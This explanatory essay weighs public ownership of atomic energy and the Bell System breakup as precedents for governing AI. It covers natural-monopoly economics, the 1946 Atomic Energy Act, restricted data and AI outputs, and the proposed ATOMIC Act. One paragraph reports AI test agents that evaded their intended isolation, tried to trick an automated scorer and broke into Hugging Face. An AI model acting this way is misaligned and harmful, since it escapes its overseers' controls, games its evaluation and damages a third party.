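# Public ownership of atomic energy and the breakup of the Bell telephone monopoly as precedents for governing AI

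## Why atomic energy and the telephone are cited in debates about AI

In 1946 the United States made atomic energy a public monopoly, meaning that only the government could own or run it, though contractors could do the work. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the plants and laboratories that had produced the atomic bomb. That year the government also proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the technology worldwide.

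Unlike atomic energy, the telephone stayed with a private company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), and the government regulated its prices and services. AT&T, its local companies, its manufacturer Western Electric and its research arm Bell Labs made up the Bell System. The Justice Department sued for monopolization in November 1974. Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 12* (2026) dates the settlement to January 1982, when AT&T agreed to give up 22 local telephone companies. The breakup took effect in 1984.

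People now cite both cases in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric. Two of her examples refer to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb: in 2024 a commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in 2025 an energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. People cite the telephone when they are worried about market power. In *Governing the AI transition* (2026), for example, Brookings looks for guidance in the 1996 law that tried to open American telecommunications to competition. Both comparisons raise the question of who should own and control a technology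 that is dangerous and also favours very large organisations.

### Danger and scale

That question contains two problems. One is danger, meaning harm to people who neither make the technology nor buy it. Someone who lives downwind of a reactor, for example, has no contract with its operator. The number of firms does not determine how large this harm is. A hundred small operators may be more dangerous than one big one, because each adds a place where something can go wrong.

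Scale is a concern because it gives firms power. When one or a few firms supply something everybody needs, they can overcharge, refuse service or keep rivals out, and their customers can't go elsewhere. The Bell System was an almost pure case of this problem because telephone calls don't injure bystanders.

Containing a danger usually means restricting access to it, through licences, secrecy or a single owner, which leaves more power with those who still have access. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the US government require tests of advanced models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* illustrated the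 mechanism with medicine, where makers of new drugs could design an approval process for generics so costly that none ever reached the market. Safety rules proposed in good faith can have the same effect.

Competition can make a dangerous technology more dangerous. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes the fear that AI companies racing to release products will cut back on safety research. Employees of these companies share that fear. In July 2026, 1,171 people who work at frontier labs (companies that train some of the most capable AI models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

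A lawsuit that September raised both problems. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Six days later four paying subscribers sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that rivals who agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to an agreement to do so, which the July signatories thought was necessary. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned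 in June that antitrust law might obstruct a coordinated pause.

Not everyone accepts that there is a conflict. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that private agreements among profit-seeking companies themselves threaten safety, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a cartel and a safety pact can look identical from outside. It bears on who should supervise a slowdown, but a company that slows down while its rivals carry on still faces pressure.

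State ownership involves the same trade-off. It transfers power from private owners to public officials, sometimes to very few of them. The American president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, and Gibbons compares that authority to that of AI company heads who decide by themselves when to release a model. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it.

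### Natural monopoly

A large firm's lead may be temporary. It lasts when the costs of production favour a single supplier, and economists call a market of that kind a natural monopoly. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the standard definition. Let C(q) be the cost to one firm of producing a quantity q as cheaply as it can. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every way of dividing the output between two firms,

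C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2),

and likewise for three firms or more. The inequality has to hold over the whole range of output that customers would buy.

Suppose a firm must spend 10 before it can produce anything, and then 1 for each unit, so that C(q) = 10 + q. One firm can make 10 units for 20, an average of 2 per unit. If two firms make 5 units each, they spend 15 apiece, or 30 in total, an average of 3 per unit. The total is still 30 if one firm makes 9 units for 19 and the other makes 1 for 11, because the second firm adds another fixed cost of 10 and saves nothing.

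The example also shows why competition alone is not enough in such markets. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of one more unit, here 1, and at that price no firm recovers its fixed cost of 10. An unregulated monopolist can charge far more than 2. American antitrust law gives little help because, as Joskow points out, it does not forbid merely having monopoly power. Legislators therefore turned to commissions that set prices directly.

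Safety rules can increase the single firm's cost advantage. In the same example, if every producer, whatever its size, must pass a test that costs 5, one firm spends 25 and two firms spend 40 in total. The single firm's advantage grows from 10 to 15. This illustrates the complaint about drug approval, which holds even if the test is worth its cost.

Growth in demand can also end a natural monopoly, without any new invention. In another of Joskow's examples, the cost function is C(q) = 1 + q², so a firm's costs rise steeply as its output grows. At a total output of 1.2, one firm spends 2.44 and two equal firms spend 2.72 between them. At an output of 2, one firm spends 5 and two spend 4. Two firms become cheaper than one when total output passes the square root of 2, about 1.41. This test is much harder to apply to a real company, such as the Bell System or an AI lab, because nobody can observe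 the costs of rivals that do not exist.

### The tools

Six tools recur in the two histories and in proposals for AI.

| Tool | Who owns the technology | What the authorities do | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The state | Run the activity themselves or through contractors | The AEC, from 1947 |
| Licensing | Private firms | Grant or refuse permission to build and operate, usually on safety conditions | Private atomic power, after a 1954 law |
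| Price and service regulation | Private firms | Limit prices and require service to all customers on equal terms | The Bell System |
| Structural separation | Private firms | Forbid a firm that controls one layer of an industry to own businesses in another | The 1956 court order that confined AT&T to regulated communications |
| Breakup | Several private firms in place of one | Divide an existing company | AT&T, in 1984 |
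| International ownership | A body set up by many states | Hand over dangerous materials and plants | The American proposal of 1946, which failed |

The state can own an industry from its start, as it did with atomic energy, or take over a private firm or industry later, which is called nationalization. Regulating an industry or buying a minority of a firm's shares is different from both.

Licensing and international ownership mainly address danger, while price regulation and breakup address scale. Price regulation and breakup suit different markets. In the example above, dividing the single firm in two raises the cost of the same 10 units by half. Breakup makes more sense where only part of an industry has heavy fixed costs and the authorities can open the rest to rivals. Joskow describes this pattern in long-distance telephone service and in electricity generation, where competitors depend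 on a network that remains regulated.

Some proposals for AI combine more than one form of public control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies' research operations into national laboratories and running their computing like a water or power utility.

### The AI industry in late 2026

The four biggest labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and SpaceXAI. All are American and private, the plainest difference from atomic energy in 1946. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations), puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. In May 2025 the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters,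 and China had 15 percent.

Brookings describes the industry as four layers: chips, cloud data centres, models and applications. Money circulates between the layers. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports experts' concern about a $100 billion partnership between OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Cloud companies invest in the labs, which spend the money on cloud computing. Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. Google works in several layers and can show its models' output to people who did not seek it out. ProMarket reports that by May 2026 more than 43 percent of Google searches returned an AI-written summary.

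It is less clear whether all this adds up to lasting market power. Schneier and Sanders observe that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. In the cost example, the lab would have to spend the 10 repeatedly. They also estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind the leading labs. Their opinion essay gives no measurement to support this estimate, but if it is roughly right, a lab that overcharges will lose customers to a free substitute. However, Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could use a financial collapse to absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads.

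An incident in July 2026 shows the danger. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, on their ability to exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Around 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked; stealing the answers seems to have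 been secondary.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their counts are approximate because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. There is little doubt about the basic facts, which closely fit the definition of danger because the company that suffered the break-in was not the one that ran the test.

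### How to judge a historical analogy

People draw opposite lessons for AI from the histories of atomic energy and the telephone. *Who should hold the keys?* (Berger, 2026) recounts a conversation in which Marshall Herskovitz held up the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI, arguing that private companies did much of the building under federal control and the country still led the world. An opinion article in The Hill treats the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against nationalization, because it put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. AEI's *On AI's 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation* uses the 1956 order against AT&T to caution against over-regulating AI, while conceding that nobody can know whether such orders slowed the field down. Brookings concludes from telephone history that rules are needed to guarantee rivals fair access, though it also finds that the old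 AT&T has in key respects reassembled itself.

Arguments like these tend to jump from a policy to an outcome. They would be better if they identified the feature of the old case that made the remedy work, then checked whether the new case shares it. Governments could control atomic energy by controlling a material, because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Several of the scholars Hatz reviews look for an equivalent in advanced chips, which are also physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. But unlike uranium, a trained model's parameters can be copied and released by anyone who has them. So the analogy may hold for training new models but fail for models already in circulation. In the telephone case, the relevant feature is a part of the network that rivals could not duplicate, with a boundary clear enough for a court to separate it from the rest.

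Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), suggests which features to check in a precedent for AI. He finds that these technologies differ in the resources a competitor needs and in whether the thing to be governed is physical. Consensus on norms also matters, and AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to create it.

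Hatz objects that an analogy can be useful even when the cases differ. A policy that failed is still a warning, and a bold proposal from 1946 can make people take bold proposals seriously now. That is a fair reason to study the past, but not to copy a remedy when the feature that made it work is missing. A harder problem is that there was only one American atomic monopoly and one Bell System, so even a well-chosen feature may not have caused the outcome. The best partial answer is to compare each industry before and after the country changed course. Congress opened atomic energy to private firms in 1954, and the Bell System was broken up in 1984.

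## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and what it reserved to the state

### Soldiers or civilians

Both main bills that Congress considered in 1945 and 1946 gave atomic energy to the state. They differed on which officials would run it and how freely scientists could talk about their work.

The first bill, known as May–Johnson, came out of the War Department. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill's drafters wanted military control to last long after the war. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it, and on October 3, 1945, President Harry Truman urged Congress to support it. The bill would have given a commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have held much of the power, and in some circumstances the president could have appointed military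 officers to both posts. Researchers who shared atomic information would have risked a fine of up to $100,000 or five years in prison.

May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9. The witnesses were close to the War Department, among them General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project. Other scientists from the project, including Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, protested and went to Washington to lobby. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and won support from groups as different as the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. (Not every scientist joined them. Robert Oppenheimer at first saw no pressing problem with the bill.)

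May relented and held a second day of hearings on October 18. Szilard testified that such a strict law would keep young scientists out of the field. Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge warned in a petition that the commission could use its own security rules to hide the decisions that critics most needed to see, a problem that applies to any secret agency.

Truman withdrew his support for the earlier bill. A Senate committee, with Condon as its adviser, spent most of November and December learning the physics. By early January it had a new bill, under Senator Brien McMahon's name, that called for five civilian commissioners. Groves disliked the bill, and the Senate then added a committee through which the armed services could object to the commission's decisions. Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947.

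The scientists got civilian control but much less openness than they wanted. The museum credits them with relaxing the restrictions on sharing research. However, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry by the historian Alex Wellerstein in The President and the Bomb, describes an early McMahon bill that emphasised research and openness, followed by last-minute changes that added heavy punishments for spreading secrets. The final text supports Wellerstein's account, since it allows the death penalty.

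### What the government owned

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five commissioners in charge. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job. If the military committee thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could refer the matter to the president for a final ruling.

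Section 15 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill about atomic energy went to it. This partly answered the petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge, because elected politicians could see the decisions that were still kept secret from the public.

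Congress built the monopoly around fissionable material. Section 5 defined this as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. The commission owned all such material in the United States, including any produced later. Anyone who had owned some when the Act passed, or who lawfully made some afterwards in private research, was entitled to compensation. A laboratory needed permission to hold any. The commission could lend material for research, medical treatment or licensed use, but it could not lend any one applicant enough to build a bomb.

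Under section 4 the commission also owned every plant that produced fissionable material, except private research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission could hire companies to run its plants, but they had to accept frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting any of the work. Wilful violations of the ownership rules carried up to five years in prison, and far more if the offender meant to harm the country.

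Section 6 reserved the making of atomic weapons to the commission, which needed the president's consent at least once a year. The president could order it to give weapons to the armed forces, but Wellerstein writes that the civilian commission kept almost the whole stockpile under Truman and that the military gained custody starting with the Eisenhower administration.

Section 7 governed civilian uses. Before licensing any new kind of use, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this rule alone prevented companies from owning nuclear power stations.

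### What stayed private

Congress regulated ore much less strictly. Private landowners kept the uranium and thorium in their ground and did not have to report them. Once ore was mined, nobody could transfer or export it without a licence, except in small quantities. The commission could set guaranteed prices for ore and could requisition ore or the land that held it, with compensation. On public land, the government reserved the uranium for itself. Congress evidently wanted private prospectors to keep looking, because it told the commission not to demand reports that would discourage them.

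Radioactive isotopes, which reactors create as a by-product, were useful in hospitals, laboratories and factories. The commission supplied them free or for a charge, giving preference to research and medicine, and had to take them back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Congress reserved permanent title to fissionable material but not to isotopes. Makers and users of medical therapy equipment did not need a licence under section 7.

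The contractors remained ordinary companies with their own shareholders and other lines of business. They could earn money by running a government plant, but they did not own the plant or what it produced. Universities and companies could do research without a licence, and section 3 directed the commission to support them with contracts and loans.

Section 11 of the act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, with compensation for existing owners. An inventor in these fields generally had sixty days to report a discovery to the commission. The act still allowed patents on civilian uses, but the commission could declare one to be "affected with the public interest". Any licensee who needed the invention could then use it for a reasonable royalty, and no court could forbid this use. Under section 13, an owner who thought the government's compensation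 for a revoked patent or requisitioned ore was too low could take half of it immediately and sue for more.

### Antitrust inside a public monopoly

One purpose listed in section 1 of the Act, subject always to national defence, was "strengthening free competition in private enterprise". Although the Act itself created a monopoly, Congress backed this purpose with a specific instruction in section 7(c). If a licensee's activities might maintain or expand a monopoly, or keep new competitors out, the commission had to refuse the licence or attach conditions to prevent this. It had to consult the attorney general about those conditions and report any such use of atomic energy it learned of. Licences also had to be non-exclusive, and licensees had to share technical information that would help others enter the field.

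These rules went further than ordinary antitrust law because the commission could act before a firm had abused its position, if the licensed activity might entrench a monopoly.

In 1946 Congress combined public ownership and antitrust, which people often discuss as alternatives, by applying them to different stages of production. The government kept control of making fissionable material, where the danger was greatest, and tried to keep the later civilian uses competitive. Owning the first stage made competition rules more necessary in the later ones, because every licensee would depend on the commission for material. If the commission had supplied only one company, that company would have had a monopoly on the civilian uses.

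The rules had two large gaps. They covered licences but not the contracts under which companies ran the government's plants. The commission could award those contracts without advertising for bids if it certified that security required this or showed that advertising was impractical, so a few contractors could gain years of experience, at public expense, that no rival had. The second gap was nuclear power, probably the largest commercial opportunity, which private firms could not enter because the Act banned licences for activities that produced fissionable material. Section 7(c) shows that Congress thought public ownership and antitrust could work together, but it is poor evidence that they did, because there was so little private industry for the rule to govern.

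### Restricted data

Physicists practised atomic secrecy before governments required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Szilard and others withheld papers from publication early in the Second World War. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Publishing it might have corrected German scientists' own faulty measurements, which led them to turn from graphite to heavy water. They never obtained enough heavy water.

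Section 10 replaced this voluntary restraint with criminal law. It defined restricted data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The definition applied regardless of who had produced the data or whether the government had paid for the work. Data left the category only if the commission decided that publishing them would not harm national security.

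The Act's rule for restricted data reverses the usual procedure, in which information is open until an official classifies it. A physicist who works out part of a bomb design alone at home has created restricted data, even if no official knows about it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The penalties for disclosing restricted data depended on the offender's state of mind. Someone with reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States, or to give another country an advantage, faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the person intended either result, the limits rose to twenty years and $20,000. A jury could recommend life imprisonment or death, but only if the person intended to injure the United States. Prosecutors needed the attorney general's express direction to bring a case. Companies and universities working for the commission could not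 normally show restricted data to an employee until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated the employee's "character, associations, and loyalty".

Congress made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project. Section 10 banned the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Section 5 prohibited the commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. The criminal provisions didn't distinguish allies from enemies either, so an American who passed restricted data to Britain to help it could go to prison for twenty years. The exchange with Britain could legally continue only if the United States approved a new treaty or agreement or Congress changed the law.

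### When an AI model produces a nuclear secret

A 1954 law replaced the 1946 Act but kept the restricted data doctrine. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the doctrine may cover the output of AI models. Their main precedent is a 1979 case involving the magazine *The Progressive*. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees for an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that Morland had combined it in a way nobody had disclosed before. A judge temporarily blocked publication.

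A language model also combines public information. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave a user workable instructions for a nuclear bomb could well be communicating restricted data, even if every fact came from an open source. The law would still require some proof of the developer's state of mind, but in the *Progressive* case the judge more or less assumed that the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article was dangerous. AI companies have made it easier to show that they had reason to expect harm by warning publicly that their models might soon help people build nuclear weapons.

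A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a particular output would be restricted data. Users can remove the filter from an open-weight model, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that its parameters might be restricted data from the moment training encoded the information in them. Publishing the model could then be a crime, and nobody could recall the copies.

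This reading of the statute is plausible, but it rests on thin case law, and the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Heidy Khlaaf, an AI scientist with a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. That is a reasonable objection to exaggerated claims about what models know, but it does not settle the legal question, because the doctrine covers people who work secrets out for themselves. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work.

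Some people would extend the doctrine beyond nuclear weapons and classify dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent, but they expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication that courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That is easier to argue for a bomb design than for a more efficient way of training models, which may have thousands of harmless uses. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters, so restrictions on releasing models may have a better chance in court than restrictions on publishing research.

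AI companies also need the government's help to check whether a model reveals restricted data, because most of their employees are not allowed to see that data. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile, had been testing one of Anthropic's models since April. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the president directed the Energy Department to develop rapid, systematic tests, including some that used restricted data.

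### The ATOMIC Act bill

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on July 27, 2026, to establish this testing in law. The Energy Department's national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks, including revealing sensitive information, bypassing safeguards and deceiving people. According to the sponsors' statement, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, and the government would have to protect the developers' trade secrets. The programme would run for seven years, with a first report to Congress within a year and annual updates after that.

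Under the bill, an AI model would cause an "AI nuclear incident" if it generated restricted data, a category that Congress created for scientists' papers and blueprints. Other such incidents include helping someone acquire a nuclear weapon unlawfully, a loss of control over nuclear weapons or facilities, and scheming by a model in connection with them (Deseret News, 2026).

It is less clear which developers and models the bill would cover. The sponsors' statement gives a single criterion for companies, at least $2 billion invested in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a company could qualify either through that investment or through the amount of computation used in training. It also reports that the bill defines advanced AI as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The newspaper writes "per second", but thresholds of this sort normally count all the operations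 in a training run.)

A threshold of 10^26 operations could miss important models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The bill has the same weakness, because some of Anthropic's best models might not count as advanced AI even though the company may well pass the $2 billion test.

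The 1946 Act avoided fixed numbers of this kind. The commission could add new substances to the definition of fissionable material, and the exemption for small plants depended on whether they could make enough for a bomb. An equivalent rule for AI would define advanced models by what they can do. It would be harder to apply than a count of operations, because someone must test the model, whereas a developer can count operations without help.

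The bill would also put no guardrails on the companies, according to Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, who described it to Deseret News as research. Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from the previous year, would go much further. It would ban the deployment of advanced models that had not gone through Energy Department testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Caprio also argued that testing the largest developers would in effect cover many smaller ones, which train their models on the output of larger models. That may be true of the knowledge that smaller models acquire this way, but a smaller model does not necessarily keep the larger one's safeguards.

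### Why a public monopoly was possible in 1946

Neither bill would transfer a model or a laboratory to the state. Congress could go further in 1946 partly because the state already had nearly everything it needed. Section 9 required the president to transfer to the commission the government's fissionable material, weapons, plants, patents and contracts, along with other property of the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that had run the bomb project. Taxpayers had already paid for the plants. The act created a public monopoly but was not a nationalization, because it mainly moved property from one part of the government to another.

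There was also no private atomic industry to buy out. The compensation clauses covered ore, patents and any small amounts of fissionable material that private researchers held. Contractors lost no established business and could hope for more government work. A government that wanted to own today's frontier labs would have to deal with companies that already have shareholders, customers and revenue.

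Finally, fissionable material was scarce and physical. Making it required large plants, which inspectors could visit. The commission could lend a university a small quantity and later demand it back, knowing that the university could not copy it. The rule against giving anyone enough for a bomb made sense only because a bomb requires a minimum amount.

People could copy information or rediscover it, so Congress relied on the threat of prison to keep it secret. Secrecy was the weaker part of the system, as Morland and Phillips later showed. But Phillips had only a design on paper. He said he had wanted to show the government that it needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

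## The Atomic Energy Commission in practice, 1947 to 1974

### Government plants, company workers

The commission owned the American atomic industry but did little of the work itself. Johnson (1954), in *AEC research program and policy*, told a meeting of physicists that the agency "relies upon other people to do its work". Its roughly 6,000 employees, almost none of them in technical jobs, arranged and coordinated the work of contractors. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, traces this method to Franklin Roosevelt in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. Roosevelt knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to build a bomb, so he brought in companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to do it under federal supervision.

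General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. A Union Carbide company ran the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky. Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the Bell System ran Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report on the second half of 1954, the total workforce that September was 141,886. Contractors employed 135,940 of these people, 60,403 to design and build plants and 75,537 to operate them. There were about 23 contractor employees for each commission employee.

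The companies bargained with their workers like any other employer, but the government could not treat a strike as a private matter. In July 1954 Union Carbide's workers at Oak Ridge and Paducah struck for three days after their unions rejected a raise of 6 cents an hour. Because Union Carbide ran both plants, a single pay dispute threatened much of the country's supply of enriched uranium. President Dwight Eisenhower appointed a board of inquiry, and in August a federal court issued an injunction against further strikes. The workers voted down the same offer in October. In November they settled for the 6 cents and another 4 cents starting in January.

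### What the money bought

Atomic plants accounted for 3 percent of the nation's construction spending in the second half of 1951, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in Atomic Energy Programs, July-December 1951*. In the year to June 1954, Congress gave the commission about $1.0 billion, and the commission spent $1.9 billion, drawing on money left from earlier years. The total cost of its plant and equipment rose from $4.6 billion to $5.7 billion over that year. In mid-1954 the commission also had about 248 million troy ounces of silver on loan from the Treasury for the electrical connections in one Oak Ridge plant.

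The commission's accounts show where the operating money went.

| Production and research costs, $ million | Year to June 1953 | Year to June 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, plutonium and other nuclear materials | 281 | 416 |
| Weapons | 236 | 219 |
| Reactor development | 91 | 85 |
| Physical research | 38 | 39 |
| Biology and medicine | 25 | 25 |

Materials and weapons accounted for 81 percent of the Atomic Energy Commission's spending in 1954, and reactors for 11 percent. Spending on materials rose by almost half in a year, while spending on reactors fell.

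The number of bombs was secret. The commission also left its weapon parts and its stocks of uranium and plutonium off its balance sheet for security reasons, so readers of its accounts could see what the programme cost but not what it produced.

The commission had a good safety record and did publish it. Physics Today's *AEC's Safety Record* (1952) gives a rate of 3.67 injuries per million hours worked in 1951, compared with 9.30 for all American industry in 1950. By 1954 the commission's rate had fallen to 2.42. In the first eleven months of that year, it counted eighteen fatal accidents and no radiation injuries.

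### Miners and downwinders

Those figures could not include cancers that appeared ten or twenty years after exposure. They also seem to have left out uranium miners, who generally worked for private companies that sold ore to the commission. The commission put its death rate at 13 per 100,000 employees, which for eighteen deaths implies a workforce of about 138,000, close to the number of people who worked for the commission and its contractors.

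Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas. In a badly ventilated mine, the gas and its decay products build up and irradiate miners' lungs. The commission's monopoly on fissionable material made it in effect the only customer for the ore. It guaranteed minimum ore prices through March 1962 and paid bonuses to encourage new discoveries. It could also have used its position as buyer to require mines to be ventilated.

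Officials had reason to know about the hazard. After the war, committees of radiation experts set limits for radioactive substances in air, because some that do little damage outside the body are dangerous to inhale (Walker and Wellock 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). The commission's own Health and Safety Laboratory studied fifteen plants that handled radium and uranium, and reported in 1954 that dust in the air and traces in workers' breath and urine were better signs of danger than contaminated surfaces. In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (as amended in 2025), Congress presumes that conditions in the mines increased lung cancer and respiratory disease, and accepts that the United States should take responsibility.

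Bomb tests exposed people outside the industry to radiation. The United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1962, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page. Many were in Nevada, and fallout reached towns far from the explosions. Americans call the people who lived in its path downwinders.

Most scientists had given up the idea of a harmless dose before nearly all of these tests. In 1934 an American committee had recommended a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day for people who worked with radiation, believing that smaller amounts were generally safe. Genetic experiments then suggested that even small amounts damage reproductive cells. In 1946 the National Committee on Radiation Protection renamed its limit the "maximum permissible dose" to convey that no amount was certifiably safe, and by 1948 it had halved the limit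 to 0.3 roentgen a week, or about 15 a year.

In the 1950s the public learned about fallout, and scientists argued bitterly over how much harm it did. The expert committees cut the limit for radiation workers to an average of 5 units a year and set limits of 0.5 for individual members of the public and an average of 0.17 for large populations. The commission adopted these limits from January 1961. The committees said they had no evidence that the old limits had been dangerously high, and Walker and Wellock add that scientists knew little about low doses. The commission therefore continued to expose people to a risk that it knew existed but could not measure.

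Congress first offered compensation in 1990, twenty-eight years after atmospheric testing ended. The law helped many downwinders and uranium miners, but only in certain states (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). It lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. Before the lapse, downwinders received up to $50,000 and people at the test sites up to $75,000, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. Legis1 reports that both groups now receive $100,000, as do uranium workers employed at any time up to 1990. The original law excluded uranium workers who started after 1971. People harmed by waste from the Manhattan Project are now eligible too, and they have filed more than 23,000 claims.

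The Congressional Budget Office expected the new terms to add $49.5 billion in spending authority between 2025 and 2029, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). The sum does not measure how many people radiation killed, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other and, as Silversmith notes, claimants do not have to prove what caused theirs. They have until the end of 2027 to apply. Stone (2025) objects that a programme with an expiry date leaves survivors wondering every few years whether Congress will renew it.

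The commission put production first even though it had no shareholders. An arms race can put as much pressure on a public agency to risk other people's health as competition puts on a company.

### The clean-up bill

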